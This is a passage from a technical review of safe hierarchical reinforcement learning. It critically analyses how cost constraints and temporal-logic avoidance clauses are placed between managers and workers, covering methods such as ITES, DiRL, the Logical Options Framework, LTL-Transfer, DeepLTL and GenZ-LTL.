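$$L^{\text{manager}}=-Q(s,g,G)+\beta_{\text{adj}}\,L_{\text{adj}}(s,g)-\beta_M\,C_M(g,s)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,g,G)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected future reward, and $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalizes subgoals that are more than about $k$ steps away. The third term favors subgoals that are probably safe, which keeps them away from the edge of a dangerous area. $Q_c$ is the expected discounted cost until the end of the episode, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier with the update

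$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+Q_c(s,g,G)-d\big)$$

The last term of the loss corrects a failure that Gorbov and colleagues observed when they used the cost model alone. The manager learned to place subgoals in safe areas behind obstacles, where the worker could reach them only by a long detour. The cost model evaluates only the endpoint, whereas $Q_c$ is trained on the cost of the whole trip.

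The weights may help explain the failure. In the maze experiments, $\beta_M$ is 800 and $\beta_{\text{adj}}$ is 20, so raising a subgoal's predicted safety by 0.1 gains the manager 80 points. The manager loses the same amount by placing the subgoal 4 units beyond the permitted distance of 1, as measured by the network that estimates distance.

The multiplier's update also has a weakness, because it compares the remaining cost with the limit for the whole episode. Suppose an episode has a total cost of 40, spread evenly, and the limit is 25. The remaining cost, averaged over all the manager's decisions, is only about 20. If the algorithm updates $\lambda$ on states from throughout the episode, $\lambda$ falls even though the episode is well over the limit.

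The worker minimizes

$$L^{\text{worker}}=-Q(s,a,g)-\beta_W\,C_M\big(\phi(s_n),s\big)$$

To calculate the second term, ITES picks a random integer $n$ from 1 to $k-1$ and uses the world model to simulate $n$ steps under the worker's current policy. The function $\phi$ reduces the simulated state $s_n$ to the variables that subgoals use, and the cost model predicts its cost. Over many updates, this trains the worker for average safety along the trip. Adding up the predicted costs of all the simulated steps instead made training less stable and the agent less safe. Gorbov and colleagues attribute this to exploding gradients and to prediction errors that accumulate over long simulated trips.

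The worker's loss penalizes unsafe steps but doesn't limit them, and averaging makes the penalty for a brief violation small. In the maze experiments, $k$ is 20 and $\beta_W$ is 6, so one unsafe step among the 19 that ITES may sample raises the loss by $6/19\approx0.32$. The worker also loses one point per time step for each unit of distance from its subgoal. The worker would therefore take the unsafe step to avoid being 0.32 units farther away for a single time step.

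### Results against the cost limits

In two of the tests, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze, and every step too close to a wall has a cost of 1. The robot observes its own position and joints but not the walls, so the cost model has to learn where they are from the robot's coordinates. What it learns would not transfer to a different maze. In the third test, a robot arm pushes an object to a target and incurs a cost while the object is in a hazardous area.

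The baselines in the table have no hierarchy. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost over five training runs.

| Task (cost limit) | ITES | Most successful baseline | Baseline with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze (25) | 88%; 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38%; 83.6 | 0%; 6.8 |
| W-shaped maze (200) | 35%; 183 ± 16.5 | 5%; 154 | 0%; 103.5 |
| Pushing (25) | 42%; 12.8 ± 0.9 | 5%; 54.7 | 0%; 6.7 |

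In the C-shaped maze, the baselines with low costs in the last column mostly stayed where they were. Their low costs are therefore not evidence of safe skill, and don't show how they would behave if they had to pass the walls to reach the goal.

Shorter tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark allow a fairer comparison, since the baselines can solve some of them. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 40, ITES had a reward of 19.6 and a cost of 32.8, while FOCOPS, a constrained method, had a reward of 15.0 and a cost of 33.7. When the task rewarded only reaching the goal, ITES had a reward of 8.6 and FOCOPS 7.6, but FOCOPS had the lower cost, 22.9 against 33.5.

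Individual runs can also exceed the limit when the average is below it. Gorbov and colleagues conclude that ITES consistently met its limits across training runs, but the C-shaped maze results contradict this if 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five runs. Costs cannot be negative, and five values between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 have a standard deviation of at most 13.4, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25. For example, four runs at about 7.5 and one at 46 would produce the published figures. The abstract of the journal version of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* claims only that mean costs stayed below the limits.

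The limit in the W-shaped maze is loose. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so a limit of 200 steps allows the robot to spend 40% of a full episode too close to the walls. With ITES, the robot was too close for about 37% of the 500-step maximum.

### Comparisons with other hierarchies

The flat baselines rarely reach the goal, so they can't be used to measure what the safety terms add to a hierarchy. For that comparison, Gorbov and colleagues built HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the manager of HRAC, the unconstrained hierarchy underlying ITES. In the C-shaped maze, all three systems succeeded about 90% of the time, and ITES had a 42% lower cost, apparently relative to HRAC-LAG. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in HRAC-LAG's cost estimates. ITES also has a cost model and a world model, so the comparison tests the accuracy of the predictions as well as the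 placement of the constraint.

In the pushing task, ITES succeeded 18% more often than HRAC, which ignores safety. Avoiding the hazardous area apparently also led the arm to a better way of pushing.

The earlier system closest to ITES is Safe HIRO, in which Schmoeller Roza and colleagues put a safety layer under the worker. Gorbov and colleagues compared the two on CarRun, where a car has to drive fast between two boundaries without crossing them or speeding. ITES earned 750 points and Safe HIRO 216, but Safe HIRO had the lower cost, −480 against −229. Costs in this benchmark can be negative because they depend on speed and distance from the boundaries. Safe HIRO's lower cost cannot be due to fewer violations, because ITES never entered the unsafe area. ITES can also learn from a cost signal that is only 0 or 1, which Safe HIRO's safety layer cannot do.

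Subgoals can also serve mainly to aid exploration. In SG-Safe, by Gorbov and colleagues, one policy generates subgoals, and a second, safe policy uses them to explore on its way to the final goal. On Safety Gym, SG-Safe succeeded in 87% of episodes and collided in 3%, compared with 40% and 5% for the best flat baseline, or about 3 collisions per 100 successes instead of 12 or 13. If a designer drops the subgoal policy after training, no manager remains to enforce a constraint, so the final policy has to be safe for the whole trip. Removing the constraint from the subgoal policy would then show how the constraint affected training, but not how well a manager protects the agent during use.

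### What happens when one level loses its constraint

The most direct test of where to place safety terms when both levels learn is an ablation of ITES in the C-shaped maze. Gorbov and colleagues trained one version with safety terms only in the manager and another with them only in the worker. The manager's terms reduced the cost substantially, and adding the worker's terms reduced it further and made it vary less. With safety terms only in the manager, the worker sometimes broke the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

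This agrees with the prediction that constraining the endpoints does not make the path between them safe. It also indicates that the manager can remove much of the danger by choosing better endpoints, at least when they are only 20 steps apart. The paper presents the comparison as training curves without a table of final costs, so the direction of each effect is better supported than its size.

The maze may favor the manager because danger there depends only on position, and a subgoal in the middle of the corridor keeps most of the trip away from the walls. The manager would have less control in a task where the danger comes from speed, or from how hard an arm pushes an object. An ablation in the pushing task could have tested this. Longer trips between subgoals would also give the worker more chances to stray.

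With only five training runs per version, chance could also produce large differences. If both versions varied as much as the full system, with a standard deviation of 17.3, their average costs would have to differ by about 25, which is as large as the cost limit, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the full system were only as good as a reduced version, it would win five out of five paired runs one time in 32.

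The ablation also doesn't show how well a designer could do by constraining only one level. A designer who could constrain only the manager would probably increase its safety weight to compensate for the unconstrained worker. The researchers would have to retune the remaining level after each removal to compare the two placements at their best.

A second ablation removed the manager. In a Safety Gym task, a flat policy trained on imagined safety had a much higher cost than ITES. The flat policy could look only 10 steps ahead, because the world model's predictions diverged over longer periods. The manager's subgoals in that task are also 10 steps apart, so the worker can look ahead as far as its next subgoal. The result supports combining the two levels, but it does not isolate the effect of the manager's constraint, because the flat policy also had to find its own way to the goal.

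### Ablations with a stricter worker

In Guo and colleagues' multi-robot system, the worker contributed most of the safety. A simple controller drives each robot toward its subgoal, and a filter based on known equations of motion keeps the robots apart. Guo and colleagues tested the controller alone, then with the filter, then with both the filter and a learned manager. Each cell gives the percentage of robots that stayed safe, then the percentage that also reached their goals.

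| Environment | Controller alone | With filter | With filter and learned manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2; 32.2 | 97.6; 49.2 | 99.8; 87.3 |
| LidarTarget | 62.4; 59.9 | 98.8; 71.0 | 99.7; 71.9 |
| LidarLine | 33.3; 33.1 | 96.9; 48.2 | 99.7; 85.8 |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0; 59.2 | 97.2; 54.7 | 98.6; 64.7 |
| LinearDrone | 74.4; 40.0 | 99.6; 42.9 | 99.8; 93.7 |
| CrazyFlie | 74.2; 74.2 | 98.6; 94.9 | 99.9; 99.2 |

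In LidarBicycle, the filter made the robots much safer but slightly less successful, because robots without a manager often got stuck or took poor routes. The learned manager mainly improved success, although it also reduced the share of unsafe robots in LidarSpread from 2.4% to 0.2%. The manager was trained without a safety constraint, so the safety improvement probably came from routes with fewer close encounters. The remaining violations come from conditions the theory doesn't cover, such as the gaps between control steps and robots that can't observe all their neighbors.

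The experiment does not test a learned manager without a filter, so it does not show how much safety the manager could provide by itself.

Similarly, in the ablation by Ahmad and colleagues, far more cars arrived with a random manager than with the barrier functions removed. Their worker, like the one in Guo and colleagues, uses a known model to rule out unsafe actions, whereas the ITES worker only receives a small penalty when a learned model predicts danger. Which level matters more therefore depends on how strong the mechanism at each level is, and the ITES result does not show that constraints generally work better on the manager.

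A driving system with corrections at both levels shows how an ablation can fail to answer the question. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the manager plans a path about once a second and the worker controls the car ten times a second. If the risk of the planned path exceeds a threshold, the manager switches to the best alternative below the threshold, or to the least risky one if none qualifies. The worker can shift its action toward that of a conservative controller. If the risk rises above the threshold during a trip that began safely, the worker stops early and the manager plans again.

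Jin and colleagues justify the second layer by pointing out that the worker's actions or sudden changes in traffic can make a safe plan risky. But their ablation removes the corrections from both levels at once, so it does not show which level prevented collisions. Together, the corrections lowered the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03% in a simulator and from 0.05% to 0.02% on recorded traffic, with almost no loss of speed. These rates are too low to be shares of the 100 test episodes, so they presumably count collisions per decision or per time step.

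### Two levels learning prices at once

ITES learns a Lagrange multiplier only for the manager and gives the worker a fixed weight on danger. If both levels learned a multiplier, the designer would not have to set the worker's weight by hand, but both multipliers would respond to the same cost signal.

Suppose the delivery robot's average cost is $20-4(\lambda_M+\lambda_W)$, where $\lambda_M$ and $\lambda_W$ are the manager's and worker's Lagrange multipliers. The limit is 10 and both multipliers start at 1, so the cost starts at 12. After each batch of deliveries, an update adds $0.3(\text{cost}-10)$ to a multiplier. If only the manager's multiplier is updated, the cost goes from 12 to 9.6 to 10.08 and soon settles at 10. If both are updated, it goes from 12 to 7.2 to 13.9 to 4.5, and the swings keep growing because each level corrects for the whole excess, which doubles the total correction.

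Halving both step sizes would prevent the swings in this example. In practice, the designer doesn't know how strongly the cost responds to each Lagrange multiplier, and that response changes as the policies learn.

Even without swings, the limit does not determine how to divide the price between the manager and the worker. Any two prices that add up to 2.5 bring the average cost to 10. If the whole price is on the manager, the robot takes long detours and its worker still cuts corners. If it is all on the worker, the manager keeps sending the robot past the stairs, and the worker may not follow those instructions. The learning rates and starting values determine which of these happens, even though the two resulting policies may deliver very different numbers of parcels.

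Convergence proofs for a single level already depend on the components learning at different speeds, in a strict order. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an order in which the value estimates learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. The multiplier then responds to a policy that has had time to adapt to it. A hierarchy with a multiplier at each level has two sets of value estimates, two policies and two multipliers. If the manager's multiplier changes while the worker is still adapting to its own, the manager reacts to costs that are about to change.

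The levels also interfere with each other's training when there are no safety penalties. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when both train together, the worker's goals may keep shifting while the manager searches for good subgoals, and the manager gets no direct feedback on whether the worker can achieve them. In a constrained system, the weight on the worker's safety penalty may therefore rise because the manager is trying subgoals that no worker could reach safely.

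If the manager keeps issuing subgoals that the worker cannot reach safely, the worker's Lagrange multiplier may never stop rising. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with a single agent given an impossible constraint, never touching the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Normalizing the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented the instability. In a hierarchy, normalization would protect the worker's training, but the worker would still be unable to reach the subgoal safely.

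Separate multipliers are easier to justify when each learner has its own constraint signal. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent updates its own multiplier after every episode, using the constraint signal it observed. The multiplier has an upper limit and learns more slowly than the value estimates. At evaluation, the researchers set the multiplier themselves and try a range of values, so the evaluation does not depend on the learned multipliers being correct. A manager and a worker do not have separate signals, since both are responsible for the same step on the stairs.

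One remedy is to use a single multiplier for both levels, as Hiraoka and colleagues do in OC3. This removes the ambiguity about how to divide the penalty between the levels, though their policies still have to adapt to each other.

Fixing the worker's safety weight, as ITES does, removes one of the two interacting updates but requires tuning. The weight is 6 in the mazes and the pushing task but 0.001 in Safety Gym, where the weight on the manager's cost model also drops from 800 to 10. Raising a safety penalty can also reduce performance. Ahmad and colleagues increased the penalty for a flat baseline in one road layout, and the share of cars that arrived rose from 9% to 58%, then fell to 18% when they doubled the penalty again.

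A hard constraint on the worker makes the order of training less important. In principle, Ahmad and colleagues' method should solve the manager's and the workers' learning problems one after the other, but alternating updates performed about as well. Their barrier constraints apply throughout training, regardless of how much weight safety currently has at either level.

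## Whether avoidance clauses survive when a logical task is split

Some safety rules apply only until the robot has done something else. Suppose the delivery robot must wash its wheels before taking samples into a clean room. A cost function that depends only on the robot's position cannot express this rule, because entering the clean room is a violation before the wash but required afterward.

### Permanent and temporary clauses

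Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such tasks. It builds on propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each time step. Let $A$ mean that the robot is in the washing station, $B$ that it is in the clean room, and $C$ that it is on the stairs. Three operators describe how propositions hold over time:

- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
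- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

With $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", the task is

$$\mathsf{F}\,B\ \wedge\ (\neg B\ \mathsf{U}\ A)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg C$$

The robot must eventually enter the clean room but stay out of it until it has reached the washing station, and it must never touch the stairs. The "until" clause also requires the robot to reach the station, since an "until" statement is true only if its second part happens.

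The formula $\mathsf{F}(A\wedge\mathsf{F}\,B)$, "reach $A$ and then $B$", looks similar to the version with "until" but is weaker because it lacks the avoidance clause. A robot satisfies it even if it drives through the clean room with dirty wheels, washes them and comes back. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) calls this a soft order and the version with "until" a hard order.

"Never $C$" is a permanent clause, which the robot can break for as long as it operates, while "not $B$ until $A$" is temporary, because the robot can break it only before reaching the washing station. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) distinguishes properties that a finite run can refute from those it can confirm. One step on the stairs refutes "never $C$", but no trip can confirm it, because the robot may still drive onto the stairs later. Reaching the washing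 station without having entered the clean room permanently confirms the "until" clause.

Software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records progress on the task. If at most one of the three propositions is true at a time, the automaton for this task works as follows:

| Current state | Robot reaches $A$ | Robot enters $B$ | Robot touches $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
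| Not washed | Washed | Failed | Failed |
| Washed | Washed | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |

Once the automaton is in the "Failed" state, it stays there. A labelling function gives the automaton its input by listing the propositions that are true in the robot's current state.

### Splitting the task between two workers

Suppose the designer trains one worker to reach the washing station and another to reach the clean room, each by the shortest route. The shortest route to the station takes 12 steps and leads through the clean room, while the way around takes 20. The first worker therefore breaks the "until" clause even if the manager calls the workers in the correct order. Both workers may also cut across the stairs.

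Liu and colleagues illustrate this failure in a gridworld modeled on Minecraft. The agent must collect wood, but not until it has an axe. A worker trained only to reach an axe may walk through a cell with wood on the way, and entering that cell counts as collecting the wood.

Copying "never $C$" into both workers preserves the permanent clause. Copying "never $B$" into both would make the delivery impossible, so the ban on the clean room must apply to the washing worker only:

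| Worker | Must reach | Must avoid on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Washing worker | $A$ | $B$ and $C$ |
| Clean-room worker | $B$ | $C$ |

The automaton supplies these lists. In each of its states, the current worker must avoid whatever leads to "Failed".

A worker with a temporary clause is also harder to reuse. After the delivery, the robot may need another wash, and this time it starts inside the clean room. The washing worker learned to stay out of that room, so it has probably never practiced driving out of it.

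### A worker for each edge of a task graph

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, present SPECTRL, a language in which the scope of each clause is explicit. "Achieve $b$" requires the robot to reach a state where $b$ holds, and "ensuring $b$" requires $b$ to hold throughout the part of the task it is attached to. A semicolon puts two parts in sequence, and "or" offers a choice. The washing task becomes

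$$\big((\text{achieve } A\ \text{ensuring } \neg B)\,;\ \text{achieve } B\big)\ \text{ensuring } \neg C$$

The inner "ensuring" ends with the first part of the task, while the outer one covers both parts.

The SPECTRL tool turns such a specification into an automaton that also stores numbers, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle so far or the lowest fuel level. It then trains a single policy that observes the automaton's state, so the clauses are not divided between workers. Success rates were at least 97% on the paper's tasks.

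Žikelić and colleagues prove that SPECTRL can express any specification with a finite time horizon. They do this by listing every permitted sequence of events as a separate alternative, so the resulting specification can be very long. Three propositions allow eight combinations at each step and over a billion sequences of ten steps.

A later method, DiRL, does divide the clauses. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) turns a SPECTRL task into a graph. Each vertex stands for a region the robot must reach, and each edge stands for a trip between regions, with a set of permitted paths. An "ensuring" clause applies to every edge in its part of the task and rules out the paths that violate it. The washing task forbids paths over the stairs on both edges, but forbids paths through the clean room only on the edge to the station.

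The DiRL paper proves that a path satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph, so splitting the task loses neither clause, though the workers can still break them. DiRL trains one worker per edge, with a reward for arriving by a permitted path, and measures how often the worker succeeds. Each edge's weight is the negative logarithm of its success rate, so the route with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success rates. As in the method by Neary and colleagues, this product is a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds.

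DiRL accounts for hand-offs by training workers in the order they act and starting each one from the states where the earlier workers on the chosen route actually stop. If the manager later reaches the same region by another route, the measured success rate no longer applies.

In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned five increasingly long tasks, while none of the other methods got past the second. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. The results include only success rates, not how often the agent broke an avoidance clause. DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited.

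SPECTRL counts a task as done once some initial part of the run satisfies it. A robot that makes its delivery and then drives down the stairs has met the SPECTRL specification, although it has violated the LTL clause $\mathsf{G}\,\neg C$. The designer has to add a separate ban on the stairs to whatever controls the robot after the delivery.

### Reward machines and reusable options

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, are automata that specify a reward function for each state. The agent learns a separate policy for each automaton state. If the machine penalizes failures, the policy for "Not washed" learns to avoid the clean room and the stairs, while the policy for "Washed" learns to avoid only the stairs. A temporary clause therefore takes effect and ends at the right time.

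The drawback is that these policies learn a particular path through one automaton, so a new task may require new training (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021, *The Logical Options Framework*). The hierarchical version, which uses options, was among the methods that did not get past the second task in the DiRL tests. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that it failed because it does not plan with a model at the upper level.

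The Logical Options Framework trains one option per subgoal, independently of any automaton. The designer divides the formula into a task part, which specifies what must happen, and a safety part, which specifies what must not. Every option's reward includes a penalty for violating the safety part. The manager then plans over the options and the automaton for the task part. When the task changes, the manager needs only 10–50 rounds of replanning and no new experience. The options can serve any task with the same subgoals and safety rules, but adding an avoidance clause requires retraining them.

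The basic version handles "never $C$" but not "not $B$ until $A$". Araki and colleagues acknowledge that a safety rule cannot change when the robot reaches a subgoal, because the options train independently. In their workaround, the designer adds a duplicate of the proposition $B$, called a safety twin, so that the clean room can be both a subgoal and a place to avoid. Each option then learns a policy for every state of the safety automaton, and the manager passes the current safety state to an option when starting it. The washing option would have one policy for before the first wash and another for after it.

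Araki and colleagues prove that the manager's plan completes the task and earns as much reward as the best possible policy, if every option is certain to reach its subgoal and each subgoal is a single state. The guarantee of completion does not cover the safety part of the task. Because the penalty for a violation is finite and the penalty for never finishing is infinite, the optimal policy crosses the stairs if that is the only route. It may also accept the finite penalty to take a shortcut when a safe route exists. Araki and colleagues note that ending the episode at the first violation would prioritize safety, but the robot would no longer be guaranteed to finish.

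The experiments say little about avoidance. They measure total reward, and only the gridworld has obstacles. The two tasks with robot arms have none.

### Checking a stored skill against a new task

LTL-Transfer reuses skills only if their clauses fit the new task. Liu and colleagues first train policies on a set of formulas, then divide those policies into skills. Each skill has a condition $e_1$ that holds while it runs and a condition $e_2$ that holds when it finishes. For the washing worker with both clauses, $e_1$ is "not in the station, the clean room or on the stairs", and $e_2$ is "in the station".

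For a new task, let $f_1$ describe the situations that leave its automaton in the current state, and $f_2$ those that move it to the desired next state. The strict test accepts a skill only if $e_1$ implies $f_1$ and $e_2$ implies $f_2$. A skill learned from "eventually $A$" fails this test for the washing task, because its $e_1$ holds whenever the robot has not reached the station, even if the robot is in the clean room. A skill that avoids both the clean room and the stairs can serve a task that forbids only the stairs, because its $e_1$ is stricter than necessary.

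A looser test accepts any skill whose conditions overlap with the task's and never include a situation that leads to failure. Both tests compare formulas rather than paths, so they reject a skill learned without the clause even if its usual path avoids the clean room.

The agent does not start a task unless some sequence of acceptable skills leads to its end, and it stops if it runs out of acceptable skills along the way. After training on 50 formulas, agents with the looser test completed over 90% of 500 new tasks on 19-by-19 grids with no violations. Tasks with hard orders were the most difficult. On a real four-legged robot, two training tasks were enough for eight new fetch-and-deliver tasks. The robot correctly declined two others, which had several "until" clauses that its skills did not cover.

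LTL2Action, which trains one policy for many formulas, broke clauses about as often as random actions did in the gridworld tests. But Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 50 formulas, and such methods normally need far more.

The absence of violations also depends on the grids being deterministic. A robot that can slip might enter the clean room while running a skill that passed the test. LTL-Transfer also accepts only formulas that a finite run can confirm, so the designer has to replace "never $C$" with a clause such as "not $C$ until $B$", which stops applying once the delivery is done.

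### Rooms with moving obstacles

A clause that must hold throughout the task can be left entirely to the workers if the manager has estimates of how reliably each worker satisfies it. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) divides a large map into rooms. In each room, a worker tries to leave by a given exit without running into moving adversaries. The manager uses estimates of each worker's chance of success to plan a route to a target room.

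The manager must remember which door the robot entered by, because the best choice in a room can depend on it. A trip to the east exit, for example, may be safe from the north door but dangerous from the south door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the manager needs no other memory of the route to make the best use of its workers.

They trained only four workers, one for each direction, and reused them in every room. Each row of the table averages 30 runs:

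| Map | Lives | Adversaries | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 rooms | 1 | 11 | 55% |
| 3 × 3 rooms | 3 | 11 | 70% |
| 5 × 5 rooms | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| 5 × 5 rooms | 5 | 23 | 57% |
| 7 × 7 rooms | 7 | 47 | 2.7% |

The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time. If it has several lives, it may therefore violate the avoidance rule and still complete a successful run. A single policy for the whole map learned to touch adversaries less often but did not learn to reach the target.

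The paper also bounds the difference between the true success value and the one the manager computes from a simplified model. The bound grows with a loss that measures how badly the model predicts each step. For the four workers, the estimated upper limits on this loss were between 0.48 and 0.78. With the discount factor of 0.99, even the smallest limit gives a bound of about 48 for a single room, although the success value lies between 0 and 1.

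Changes in the starting states make the bound even looser. During training, the agent starts from every door equally often and the adversaries start in arbitrary places, but in use, both starting positions depend on the previous rooms. The bound for the whole map contains the largest ratio between the two sets of starting probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, this factor is almost 14,000.

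Delgrange and colleagues describe the measured values as close to the predicted ones, but in the 3-by-3 map with three lives, the manager's model predicted a discounted value of 0.43 and the measured value was 0.01. Starting states are less of a problem for LTL-Transfer, because it tests each skill from every cell of its small grids.

### Wrong labels

All these methods assume the labelling function is correct. In practice, a camera or another sensor has to detect the washing station, and it may be wrong.

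The consequences of a sensor error depend on the clause. If the sensor misses the stairs, the robot may drive onto them while the automaton stays in a normal state. If it reports stairs where there are none, the robot stops unnecessarily. The temporary clause depends on labels for two places. If the sensor misses a completed wash, the clean room stays off limits, which is safe but delays the robot. If the sensor falsely reports a wash, the automaton moves to "Washed", and the manager starts the clean-room worker, whose own requirements don't keep it out of the clean room. The robot then carries dirt into the clean room even though every worker meets its own requirements.

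Requiring three consecutive reports of the washing station would nearly eliminate independent errors, but not a persistent one, such as mistaking a similar-looking sink for the station. Success rates based on the same labels would also count the trip as a success. To measure how often the "until" clause holds, a designer needs a record of the wash that doesn't depend on those labels.

### Paths that block a later clause

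Like the option that ended on the dangerous landing, a worker can obey every clause on its own edge and still make the rest of the task impossible. Suppose the washing station has a north bay 10 steps away and a south bay 18 steps away. From the north bay, the only way to the clean room is over the stairs. The washing worker picks the north bay because it is closer, and breaks no clause. The clean-room worker then has to cross the stairs or give up. The problem does not show in the automaton's state, which is "Washed" in both bays.

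DiRL would measure a low success rate for the clean-room worker when it starts from the north bay, but it would not retrain the washing worker to prefer the south bay. If the designer listed the two bays as alternative subgoals, DiRL could choose the better route. The Logical Options Framework avoids the problem by requiring each subgoal to be a single state, which is impractical for robots with continuous positions.

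Another remedy is to give each worker information about the rest of the task. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains each option's policy with the later subgoals as an input, and *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) makes each sub-task's policy depend on the sub-tasks that remain. With "then the clean room" in its input, the washing worker could learn to use the south bay. It also needs the later avoidance clauses, since the north bay is a bad choice only because the stairs are off limits. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) object in *DeepLTL* that future-dependent options do not account for safety constraints during planning.

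### One policy for many formulas

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a single policy instead of separate workers. The policy receives the whole formula as input, and the method rewrites the formula as the robot makes progress. Once the robot has washed its wheels, "not $B$ until $A$" is satisfied and disappears, which leaves $\mathsf{F}\,B\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg C$. The task is never split, so no clause is lost that way, but the policy has to interpret formulas it has never seen. The tests drew on sets of up to about $10^{39}$ tasks.

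DeepLTL simplifies the input by using an automaton to list the ways of completing the task, each as a sequence of events to reach and events to avoid. For the washing task, the sequence is "reach $A$, avoid $B$ and $C$", then "reach $B$, avoid $C$". A single policy receives the whole sequence, so it can prepare for later steps. If there are several sequences, DeepLTL picks the one with the highest estimated value. For example, if the task is to reach either a green or a yellow target while avoiding blue areas, it can choose the yellow target because the way there is safer.

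In Jackermeier and Abate's tests on 16 complex tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 86–100% of episodes and LTL2Action in 7–100%. But DeepLTL treats avoidance as part of its reward, which is 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for breaking a clause, and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe 100-step route has an expected value of 0.37. A 40-step route with a 10% chance of a violation at step 20 has an expected value of 0.52, so the policy would take the riskier route. Jackermeier and Abate accept a slightly lower chance of completing the task in exchange for speed.

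In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) return to handling the task one step at a time. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains a single policy on random pairs, each consisting of one event to reach and a set of events to avoid. It treats avoidance as a constraint in every state. A learned function estimates the worst future violation, and a Lagrange multiplier that varies with the state determines how heavily that violation is penalized.

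GenZ-LTL also merges the sensor readings for everything the robot must currently avoid into one "avoid" reading. Before the wash, this reading would give the distance to the clean room or the stairs, whichever is closer. After the wash, it would include only the stairs. The policy therefore does not have to learn what a clean room is, and the temporary clause ends when the clean room is no longer included in the reading.

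The researchers tested five methods on new formulas, including tasks in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among colored areas. The first two columns of results cover the four hardest finite tasks. The last column covers three endless tasks with an "always avoid" clause, in episodes ten times as long as in training.

| Method | Success | Violations | Violations in endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
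| LTL2Action | 12% | 17% | Not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 70% | 9% | 14–40% |
| RAD-embeddings | 70% | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 3% | 13–39% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 3–7% |

GCRL-LTL searches the automaton to combine policies for single subgoals, while RAD-embeddings gives one policy a learned summary of the automaton. RAD-embeddings had almost no violations, but it left 30% of the tasks unfinished. DeepLTL averaged 3%, with a rate of 12% on one task and zero on the other three.

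In the endless tasks, a permanent clause becomes harder to keep over time. If the risk is constant, a 39% violation rate over ten training lengths corresponds to about 5% per training length, and a 7% rate to about 0.7%. A policy can therefore seem fairly safe in tests of ordinary length and still violate "never $C$" in more than a third of long runs.

Guo and colleagues attribute the lower violation rates to the constraint and the success on long tasks to focusing on one subgoal at a time. DeepLTL's policy had been trained only on sequences up to a certain length. With GenZ-LTL, violations stayed near zero even in chains of ten subgoals with avoidance clauses. But GenZ-LTL also had the merged sensor readings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

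Working on one subgoal at a time brings back the problem of the north bay. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, GenZ-LTL, can fail on a solvable task because it completes subgoals greedily. If the robot does not reach a subgoal in time, the method switches to an alternative, and the avoidance clauses still apply during the failed attempt. Switching helps when a subgoal is out of reach, but not when the robot has already reached the wrong bay. This weakness probably doesn't show in ZoneEnv, since a robot on an open floor can usually drive around an area it must avoid. A building with one-way doors or dead ends would better test whether DeepLTL makes up for its weaker handling of avoidance by taking the whole sequence into account.
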